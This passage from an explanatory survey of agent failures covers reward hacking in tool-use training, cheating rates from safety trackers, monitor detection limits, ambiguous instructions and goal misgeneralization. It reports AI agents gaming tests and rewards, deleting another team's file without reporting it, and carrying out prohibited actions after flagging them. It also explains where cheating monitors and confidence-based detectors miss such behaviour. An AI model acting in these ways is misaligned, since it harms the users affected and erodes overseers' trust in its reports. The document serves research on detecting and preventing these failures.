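| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 51.4% | 56.0% | 84.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 36.0% | 66.1% | 62.2% | 61.9% |

The smallest model made many more needless calls after training. Partial credit can't be the main reason, because the all-or-nothing reward made the problem far worse. This test covers only requests that no tool fits, not those where the right tool is obvious but the values are missing, as with the empty payment.

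Later work keeps the separate terms but varies how they combine. *TInR* (2026) sums a tool score and a parameter score. *ToolSample* (2025) gives credit for parameter names only if the tool name is right, which wouldn't affect the empty payment because its tool name is right. *MATCH* (2026) describes other designs, including a purely binary reward and one that changes how strict the scoring is during training.

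### Searches that don't affect the answer

A research agent answers questions by searching the web and other sources. Its training reward usually has one term for well-formed output and one for a correct answer:

`R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer`

Rewards for well-formed tool calls and for the final answer don't depend on whether the agent used what it found. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting failure tool-call hacking. The agent makes well-formed calls and gives answers that score well, but its reasoning doesn't causally depend on what the tools return.

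Suppose the plumber has charged $120 every month. An agent opens the latest invoice, ignores it and pays the usual $120. If this invoice is also for $120, a scorer will find neither a wrong action nor a wrong argument in the two calls. The agent still failed to take the amount from the invoice, but this causes a wrong argument only when the price changes.

Ma and colleagues describe two signs of tool-call hacking: changing the search results doesn't change the agent's reasoning or answer, and the agent relies on one tool whatever the question. When they retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and the usual reward, the agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages the search finds. This imbalance is a problem with the choice of action, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignores the results.

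Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, gives every search result an ID. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and cite the IDs of those it relied on. The reward then has three parts:

- The citation reward is 1 for a step if the statement is well formed, consistent and cites only real IDs, and −1 otherwise. An agent that says the results were helpful but cites none gets −1.
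- The evidence reward tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the results. If the agent called them helpful, the trainers replace the cited text with something off topic and measure how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and no change earns nothing. If the agent called the results unhelpful, they insert a relevant-looking passage and reward a rise instead.
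- The answer reward combines a model's judgement of whether the cited evidence supports the answer with a score for correctness. Support counts for more early in training, and correctness takes over as the agent improves.

The final reward is the average of the three, or −1 if the basic format is invalid. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way and tested it on seven sets of questions, with another model judging the answers. It scored 4 to 11 percentage points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher, which had the same tools. On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, its accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 67.4%. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, adding an irrelevant tool reduced the original DeepResearcher's accuracy from 38.9% to 31.8%, but the Proof-of-Use agent's only from 45.6% to 43.9%.

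Better answers are only indirect evidence that the agent uses its searches. In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher reasoned as if it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say this pattern was consistent, but they give only one example and no rate. The evidence reward also tests only the agent's statement about whether a result was helpful, so an agent could learn to make that statement depend on the search results without making its answer depend on them. Only the judge of the answer could then detect the problem.

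### Penalties for commands that do nothing

Rewarding intermediate steps creates new scores to game. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding agent's work into stages, such as reproducing a fault or verifying a repair, and rewards each stage that meets its goals. A language model judges whether some of those goals are met. If a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times.

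To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for individual tool calls. A program applies six rules, which penalize:

- running the same command a third time in a row
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- shell commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- a turn without any action, unless it is the last
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between

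There is no bonus for avoiding these, so the agent can't collect points by making many harmless calls. Let `α` be 1 if the whole run succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let `β` be 1 or −1 for a stage. A step normally earns

`r = α + 0.5β` in a successful run, or `r = α + 0.2β` in a failed one

and a step that breaks a rule earns −1 or `r`, whichever is lower. In a successful run, a step in a completed stage earns 1.5, but an empty command in that stage earns −1. The stage rewards and penalties apply only when none of the agent's attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. In between, every step earns `α`.

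Wang and colleagues tested the penalty by training Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without it. The model trained with the penalty solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.4% for the model trained without it. The model trained without the penalty repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with it. With the penalty, the targeted behaviour almost disappeared.

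An empty shell command is a wrong argument if errors are classified by tool name, but a wrong action if they are classified by plan, because the plan doesn't need that step. The rules all target unneeded steps like this one, and none of them covers an edit to the solution that merely returns the values the tests expect. Such an edit changes a file, runs once and may pass the tests, so it could earn the full 1.5 unless the stage's judge objects. Penalized commands nearly disappeared, but that doesn't show whether the agent also stopped gaming the contents of its edits.

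### What current cheating rates count

The company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table also includes figures from a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

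| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best recent models rarely cheat in these scenarios, but the tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so we can't use the two sets of rates to measure progress.

The rates combine tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, without separating wrong actions from wrong arguments. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Deleting a file was the right kind of action, but choosing that file was a wrong argument. Finishing without a report was a wrong action. The tracker counts both failures as one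 run with cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or takes a prohibited action. This definition, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also covers some wrong arguments, such as running an approved tool against the wrong computer, though it sounds closer to wrong actions alone. AISI's monitor, a language model, labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so AISI could report wrong arguments and wrong actions separately. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

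### Whether intent matters more than where the hack occurs

Editing a test and hard-coding the expected answer both let an agent pass without solving the task. One could argue that this shared purpose matters more than the method, and that if developers block one method, the agent will just use another. GPT-5's varied strategies and the large effect of a stricter prompt both fit this view. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

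However, intent is hard to establish from a log. In one case that Zhong and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program prefer new option names over old ones, but the altered test expected the old ones. The model kept the old names as the preferred ones and explained this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation. Intent is clearer in other cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in security tests and then carried them out anyway.

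Where the hack occurs still matters for prevention, since read-only tests stop only one form of cheating. Intent may matter more for detection. Some error detectors flag values that the model is unsure of. Suppose an agent can't read a smudged invoice and gives $120 a probability of 0.55 and $1,200 a probability of 0.45. A detector that flags anything below 0.9 will flag the agent's guess. But an agent that has learned to pay one cent per invoice may give that amount a probability of 0.99, because training rewarded it, and the detector would miss the hack.

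This prediction follows from how the training works, and it also applies to an agent that has learned to edit the ledger. It is less certain for the models in ImpossibleBench, which chose to cheat while working on a task and may have hesitated first. Monitors that read the whole log don't rely on the model's confidence, but those that Zhong and colleagues tried detected only 42–65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86–89% on the less complex LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues didn't break these figures down by strategy, so we can't tell whether fitted solutions went undetected more often than edited tests.

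One check that doesn't depend on confidence is to change something the agent may be relying on and see how its behaviour changes. In ImpossibleBench, a solution that follows the altered test instead of the specification must have been fitted to the test. In Proof-of-Use, a judgement that stays the same after its evidence is removed didn't depend on that evidence. An evaluator could similarly change the total on one of the invoices. An honest agent would change its payment to match, while the agent that has learned to pay one cent would still pay one cent.

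## Instructions that leave the goal or a value unspecified

A badly chosen score misleads an agent during training, but a deployed agent can also go wrong because its instructions are incomplete or mistaken. Suppose a shop manager gives an agent three requests. "Refund the customer" specifies the action but not the amount. "Deal with order 4471" specifies one value, the order number, but not whether to refund, replace or cancel the order. "Refund $800 on order 4471" specifies the action and the values, but the manager meant $80.

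An agent that refunds $800 in the third case has followed its instructions exactly. The call is a wrong-argument error only because the manager meant a different amount. The agent can catch the mistake only if something else contradicts the figure, such as an order record showing a price of $80.

Agents often overlook such contradictions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent can complete one task, but the other has a single flaw that should make it ask or refuse. In one flawed task, the user says that the 2024 draft of a policy is the approved one, but the official registry lists 2025. Across 17 models, agents handled both tasks correctly in only 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence, the lowest rate among eight kinds of flaw.

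Whether a request is incomplete depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context don't determine a single intended sequence of actions. "Refund the customer" is therefore complete if the shop gives only full refunds and the customer has only one order. People often leave out details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which people asked to convey a complete instruction through a chat window included every detail only 34% of the time.

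### Defaults, inferences and inventions

An agent that doesn't ask for a missing value can infer it from context, use a default or invent one. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al., 2025) illustrates the first two with a contact list. If the user wants to call "Alex from work", the agent can infer the number, because only one Alex has a work number. If the user wants to text Maya, who has two numbers, the agent picks her default number, which is the wrong one.

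*ClarEval* (2026) gives an example of invention. A user asked a coding model to "organize" a list, which leaves both the action and its details open. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking. A stronger model, GPT-5, asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order.

Models can often guess the requirements that a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), three models reliably met an average of 41.1% of unstated requirements, but changing the prompt could change which ones they guessed.

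### How often agents ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three benchmarks, removed one or two pieces of information from each task, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
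| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

In about 18% to 35% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, agents could reliably work out the missing information, so a perfect agent wouldn't score 100%. But many of the other gaps did matter. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task at least once in three attempts, but only 47% of the incomplete ones without the question tool and 78% with it. Vague wording could be worse than an omission. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently made a wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

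Agents also ask less often than their own judgements suggest they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action and let them choose to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. When the same models then attempted the tasks with tools, all of them asked less often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

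We can compare the two kinds of gap directly using Liu and colleagues' results. Among pairs in which the agent completed the flawless version, agents correctly asked or refused in about 63% when a parameter was missing but in only 48% when the action was ambiguous, averaged over the 17 models. All but one model did worse on ambiguous actions. The categories use different tasks, with only 30 to 39 pairs each and one run per task, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

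An agent may also notice the problem too late. Seven models in these tests cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

### Wrong-goal execution

In *GIST-CMTF*, Babu and Shukla (2026) use "wrong-goal execution" for a valid sequence of tool calls that serves a goal the user didn't intend. Suppose a user says "take care of this email" and wants a reply, but the agent finds the email and deletes it. Both calls work, and the second follows sensibly from the first. The deletion is the wrong-action error, because finding the email was right under either goal.

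Their system extends an earlier method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), which describes each tool by the information it needs and the result it produces. Given a goal, CMTF finds a minimal chain of tools that reaches it and shows the model only the next one. But CMTF needs to know the goal in advance. GIST-CMTF first lists possible goals with confidence scores, of which `p1` is the highest and `p2` the second highest. In its simplest form, it asks the user a question if

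`p1 < τ` or `p1 − p2 < δ`

which means that the likeliest goal is too uncertain or the runner-up is too close. It can also consider missing details, vague verbs such as "handle", and whether the action would delete something or be visible to others.

Babu and Shukla tested six methods with seven models on 120 tasks that used simulated tools. The table compares GIST-CMTF with a version of it that always accepts the most likely goal.

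| Request | Tasks | Success, likeliest goal | Wrong goal, likeliest goal | Success, GIST-CMTF | Wrong goal, GIST-CMTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 90.4% | 8.6% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| Ambiguous goal | 40 | 52.9% | 46.8% | 97.5% | 2.1% |
| Missing value | 30 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 98.6% | 0.5% |
| Question required | 10 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 120 | 80.1% | 19.4% | 97.0% | 2.5% |

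Nearly all the improvement came from ambiguous goals. When a value was missing, the simpler version, CMTF, already succeeded almost every time, and it asked a question in 66% of those runs. This is probably because a tool that needs a recipient can't run without one, so CMTF presents a question as the next necessary step. An ambiguous goal doesn't leave a required input missing in this way. GIST-CMTF's main drawback was that it asked unnecessary questions in 16.8% of the runs with clear requests.

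Agents that saw all 32 tools and didn't have to commit to a goal in advance recorded no wrong-goal executions, so the 19.4% doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents pursue the wrong goal. These agents failed in other ways, however, and succeeded only 53.5% of the time. Strong models had little to gain from GIST-CMTF. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 97.5% with all the tools to 100% with GIST-CMTF, while the much weaker Nova 2 Lite's rose from 25.8% to 89.2%. The tests also gave the system a fixed list of possible goals, which real users don't provide.

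### When a question is worth its cost

Let `p` be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, `C` the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and `q` the cost of asking. Acting immediately has an expected cost of `p × C`. Asking costs `q` and nothing more, provided the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

`p × C > q`, or equivalently `p > q / C`

Suppose a question takes up $1 of the manager's time. The agent is 90% sure that by "refund the customer" the manager means the $80 price without the $5 delivery charge. If it is wrong, sending the $5 later takes $4 of extra work. The expected cost of guessing is 0.10 × $4 = $0.40, which is less than the $1 cost of asking, so the agent should refund $80 without asking.

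Told to "deal with order 4471", the agent is 95% sure that the manager wants to cancel the order. If the manager wanted it shipped, cancelling would lose a $60 sale. The expected cost of guessing is 0.05 × $60 = $3, so the agent should ask, even though it is more confident than in the first case. Whether to ask depends on the costs, not on whether the doubt concerns an action or a value. For example, an agent should ask whether to refund $80 or $8,000, but it shouldn't ask which of two ways to look up the order.

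This is an example of the value of information, an idea that *ToolGate* (2026) traces to Howard (1966). *MICE for CATs* (2025) uses similar reasoning to decide whether an agent should make a call. The agent needs to be at least 50% confident if a wrong call does as much harm as a right one does good, and more confident if a wrong call does greater harm.

In GIST-CMTF's terms, the threshold `τ` should be `1 − q/C`. That is 75% for the refund and about 98% for the cancellation, so an agent with a single threshold would ask too many questions in one case or too few in the other. Babu and Shukla likewise recommend stricter thresholds for riskier tools.

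Agents ask fewer questions when the user is less available. In one experiment by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. Its partial-progress score was 64.9% in the first case and 56.0% in the second. Agents seem less sensitive to the consequences of a wrong action. In Liu and colleagues' tests, they correctly asked or refused 58.5% of the time on tasks that would change something and 61.8% on tasks that only requested information.

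A question is also less useful if the answer leaves some doubt. If the probability of error after the answer is `p′`, the agent should ask when `(p − p′) × C > q`. Pochampally's simulated user answered every question with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent went on to make the call 97.5% of the time after simple requests for permission, but only 75% of the time after questions that also asked for information, since "yes" doesn't supply a missing fact.

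The rule does not prevent the mistaken $800 refund. The agent has no reason to doubt the figure, so it estimates that `p` is close to zero.

### Choosing between questions about tools and values

An agent may be unsure about both the tool and its arguments, and must then decide what to ask about first. SAGE-Agent, a system by Suri and colleagues, assigns a degree of belief to each complete call the user might want. Here is an invented example for a request to "sort out" an order containing a lamp and a chair.

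| | Lamp | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Replace | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the agent doesn't ask a question, its best choice is to refund the lamp, which is right with probability 0.50. If it asks whether to refund or replace, it can choose the most likely call in the row the user picks, which is right with probability 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. If it asks which item the user means, it can choose the most likely call in that item's column, which is right with probability 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. The agent should ask about the item, because that raises the probability by 0.30 instead of 0.10.

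SAGE-Agent penalizes repeated questions about the same parameter and stops asking when the best remaining question would gain too little. Unlike the rule above, it treats all wrong calls as equally bad.

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, a set of 716 tasks in areas such as travel and document editing. With GPT-4o on the ambiguous tasks, 59.7% of SAGE-Agent's calls were fully correct, compared with 42.9% for a basic agent that could also ask questions. SAGE-Agent's match with the right tools was 86.0%, compared with 70.4% for the basic agent, and its match with the right parameters was 71.8%, compared with 62.6%. It also asked fewer questions, 1.39 per task instead of 2.68. But it still asked 1.08 questions per task when requests were complete.

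These results mostly concern missing values, because Suri and colleagues made requests ambiguous by hiding arguments or took existing requests with unclear parameters. The method also seems better suited to missing values, because it scores each possible call by how certain the call's arguments are and treats the proposed tools as equally likely. Suppose the agent considers `cancel_order(4471)` and `refund_order(4471)`. Neither call lacks a value, so both get the maximum score of 1. If the agent follows the published procedure literally, it will make one of the calls without asking which the user wanted.

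*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent report its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. This could help with wrong-goal execution, where an agent may be sure how to delete an email but unsure whether the user wants it deleted.

### Required fields and confirmed goals

Making a tool's important fields compulsory is one possible remedy for missing values, while confirming the goal before the agent starts is a remedy for instructions that leave the action open. Babu and Shukla's results support treating the two problems differently, since tool requirements dealt with missing values but ambiguous goals needed a separate check.

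Once the user answers, though, the two gaps look similar. The next table shows Pu and colleagues' results on MCP-Atlas, averaged over five models. Many tasks lacked two pieces of information, so the groups overlap.

| What was missing | Example of a question | Solved without asking | Solved with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the summary cover? | 42.7% | 70.0% |
| Constraint | What counts as a "top" customer? | 33.5% | 71.8% |
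| Input | Which dataset is the latest? | 39.6% | 75.9% |
| Context | Which team should get the report? | 83.3% | 86.7% |

A missing goal in these tasks often means an unclear deliverable rather than an open choice of tool, so the tasks match the two gaps only loosely. Still, asking brought tasks with missing goals to about the same level as tasks with missing constraints or inputs. The two gaps therefore seem to differ mainly in how to detect them.

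A compulsory field catches a missing value but not an invented one, and a model that has to enter something may make it up. It would be safer to let the model enter "unknown" and have the software ask the user, instead of relying on the model to ask. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) shows why relying on the model is risky. An agent turned engineering briefs into specifications and labelled the values it had assumed. Limiting its questions to those values stopped needless questions about complete briefs, but it lost three correct outcomes because the agent didn't ask about assumptions it had itself labelled. The paper suggests requiring an answer for certain missing fields, but it didn't test this and warns that compulsory questions could add work without improving the result.

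Waiting for a call to fail has a similar limitation. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) can ask a question after missing information causes a tool call to fail, but in wrong-goal execution the calls succeed, so no failure prompts a question.

Merging the shop's tools into a single `order` tool with a required `operation` field would turn an unspecified action into a missing value. But a model that would have guessed which tool to call can just as easily guess the field's value.

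Explicit rules about when to ask could help with both gaps. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested were 97.3% to 100% accurate, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. A shop could tell its agent to ask whenever a request names an order but no operation, or whenever neither the request nor the order record gives the refund amount. These rules would miss the mistaken $800 refund, because the amount is filled in and the manager would confirm that the goal is a refund. To catch it, a rule would have to make the agent compare the amount with the order record.

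## Goal misgeneralization as skilled pursuit of the wrong target

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its instructions are clear and its training score is sound. For example, the invoice-paying agent described earlier pays a forged invoice because every invoice in its training was genuine.

In goal misgeneralization, unlike in wrong-goal execution, the request can be perfectly clear. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) also distinguishes it from failures caused by a badly chosen reward. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its training reward in a new setting.

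### A policy with a goal as an input

To separate an agent's skill from its target, we can write its policy as

`π(a | s, g)`

where `s` is the situation, `g` is the goal and `a` is the whole next action, such as a complete tool call with its arguments. An agent can be good at turning situations and goals into actions and still have the wrong `g`.

Let `g` be "pay what the company owes" and `g′` be "pay every invoice". If `S` is the set of situations that occur in training, and every invoice in `S` is genuine, then a skilled agent behaves identically under both goals:

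`π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, g′)` for every `s` in `S`

No reward for behaviour in `S` can favour one goal over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows that training under it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside `S`.

Many trained agents have no separate input for a goal. Their policy is just `π(a | s)`, and the goal `g` is an observer's description of what the behaviour seems to aim at.

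### Early experiments with coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used small neural networks that learned arcade-style games from images.

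| Game | Training | Changed test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Agent ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Agent went to the corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Agent usually chose the gem (89%) |
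| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

A program generated the CoinRun levels, so the agent couldn't memorize a route and had to learn to dodge enemies in unfamiliar places. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent had no reason to prefer the coin to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and showed that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

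In the game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was most of the work. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

The yellow gem is a less clear case because each object in the test shared one feature with the yellow line. Choosing the gem is an error only if the designer cared more about shape than colour.

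Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling the two failures apart. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path. One averages over rewards the agent might be pursuing, and the other over fixed rules of behaviour with no goal. If the first predicts the path better but the agent earns little of the intended reward, the agent has pursued the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

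### One wrong value or many wrong steps

In the cheese maze, the plan is `go_to(cheese)`, but the agent carries out `go_to(corner)`. Compared with the plan, this is a single wrong-argument error, and the goal looks like a corrupted parameter.

The number of errors changes if we judge each move separately. Suppose the route to the corner takes 30 moves and shares its first 12 with the route to the cheese. The other 18 lead away from the cheese, so one wrong destination counts as 18 wrong moves. These are wrong actions if the agent has a separate tool for each direction, such as `move_up`, and wrong arguments if it has a single `move(direction)` tool. If the two routes separate at the start, every move is wrong for the user, even though each is right for reaching the corner.

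Some misgeneralized goals look like wrong actions rather than wrong arguments, even at the level of the plan. Collecting keys is a different kind of step from opening chests, so the mouse that hoards keys takes a wrong action. Paying a forged invoice is also a wrong action, because the company owes nothing and no amount would be right.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was aiming for the wall at the end of the level by making that wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, so it had apparently learned to pursue a direction rather than a location. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

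In Reason's terms, a misgeneralized goal also leads to a mistake rather than a slip, and the agent will repeat it whenever the situation returns. Suppose an agent picks the wrong one of two destinations at random in 10% of runs. If we run it three times and take the majority choice, the result is wrong only 2.8% of the time. An agent that has wrongly learned to go to the corner will choose the corner all three times, so taking the majority doesn't correct the error.

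### Changing the target inside a maze network

If the goal is a separable part of the agent, it should be possible to change it and leave the skill intact. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze.

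Mini and colleagues first ran the network in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The network therefore pursued different goals in different mazes, partly depending on how close the cheese was.

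About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In eleven of these, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven grids with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

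They then chose a place in the maze and set a single activation there, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a high value. The agent often went to that place instead of to the real cheese. This required no further training, and the agent could still navigate the maze, so the intervention is close to changing `g` without changing the rest of `π`.

The edit gave only partial control, however, and worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels helped slightly, but moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network's goals are redundant and spread out, so there is no single place to correct them.

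### Planners that reject impossible targets

Some agents do have explicit targets. A planner may use one learned model to propose future states and another to work out how to reach them. The proposed states can be impossible, and a planner that accepts them will make plans that can't work. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) adds an evaluator that checks each target first.

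In one test game, the agent has to find a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. It can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can no longer reach any state in which it lacks the sword. About 3% of the targets that one planner's model generated were states that could never occur, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach.

The evaluator estimates `D(s, g)`, the number of steps needed to get from state `s` to target `g`. After each step to a new state `s′`, it updates the estimate:

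`D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)`

The value is 0 if `s′` meets the target and infinite if the game ends without meeting it. The estimates for unreachable targets therefore keep growing, so the planner can reject targets it is unlikely to reach in time. Zhao and colleagues also had to train the evaluator on impossible targets, including ones the planner's own model had proposed. Ordinary experience contains only states the agent has reached, so the evaluator would otherwise have had no examples of targets to reject.

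The evaluator reduced the number of plans built on impossible targets and improved performance in unfamiliar versions of the game. It can be added to an existing planner, which shows that a system can check a target separately from the actions that pursue it. But it only checks whether the agent can reach the target, and a misgeneralized goal is usually reachable. The corner of the maze and the payment to the fraudster would both pass. Rejecting them would require checking whether the user wants the target.

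### Language models that learn a shortcut

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them. In the biased version, the correct answer was always option A. The reward went only to correct answers, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The control version used the same questions with the options shuffled.

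On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after the control training and chose option A 33% of the time. After the biased training, it scored about 26%, close to chance, and chose option A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% after the control training and 31% after the biased training.

Accuracy alone can't show whether the models had lost their skill or only misdirected it, so Mishra and colleagues also examined their written reasoning. The table gives the share of questions on which the reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose the wrong option. A language model judged most of these cases. A stricter automatic check tested only whether the last number in the reasoning was correct.

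| Model | Control, judge | Biased, judge | Biased, number check | After retraining, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% | 11.1% |

The two measures differ widely for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both rose sharply after biased training. In one case the model explicitly rejected A in its reasoning and then chose it anyway. If the model had submitted its answer through a tool, this would have been a wrong-argument error, even though the model had already worked out the correct value. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward, so an ambiguous reward doesn't always produce the wrong goal.

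The bias also spread to other questions. On one prompt about a moral choice, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. The model had become biased toward the first position, not toward harm. However, "always choose A" is a very simple goal, and these models only answered questions rather than acting over many steps.

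*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied tool-using agents that chose the wrong action. Reinforcement learning led agents to associate a superficial feature of the prompt, such as a formatting tag, with a particular tool. They then called the tool when the tag was present, even if the task didn't need it. The association formed only for tools the agent had already learned to use reliably. In one comparison, the agent learned the search task but not the code task, and the effect appeared only in search. Greater skill may therefore make this error more likely.

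*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an older example in which a language model also acted needlessly. In a test, Gopher had to evaluate expressions and ask for the values of any unknown variables. When there were none, it still asked a redundant question.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a more extreme case. They taught a small model to act either as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on label A only. Accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero, because the training had made the model act as Alice every time. This shows that training on one set of tasks can switch off a skill elsewhere without erasing it, but the researchers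 had planted both behaviours, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens naturally.

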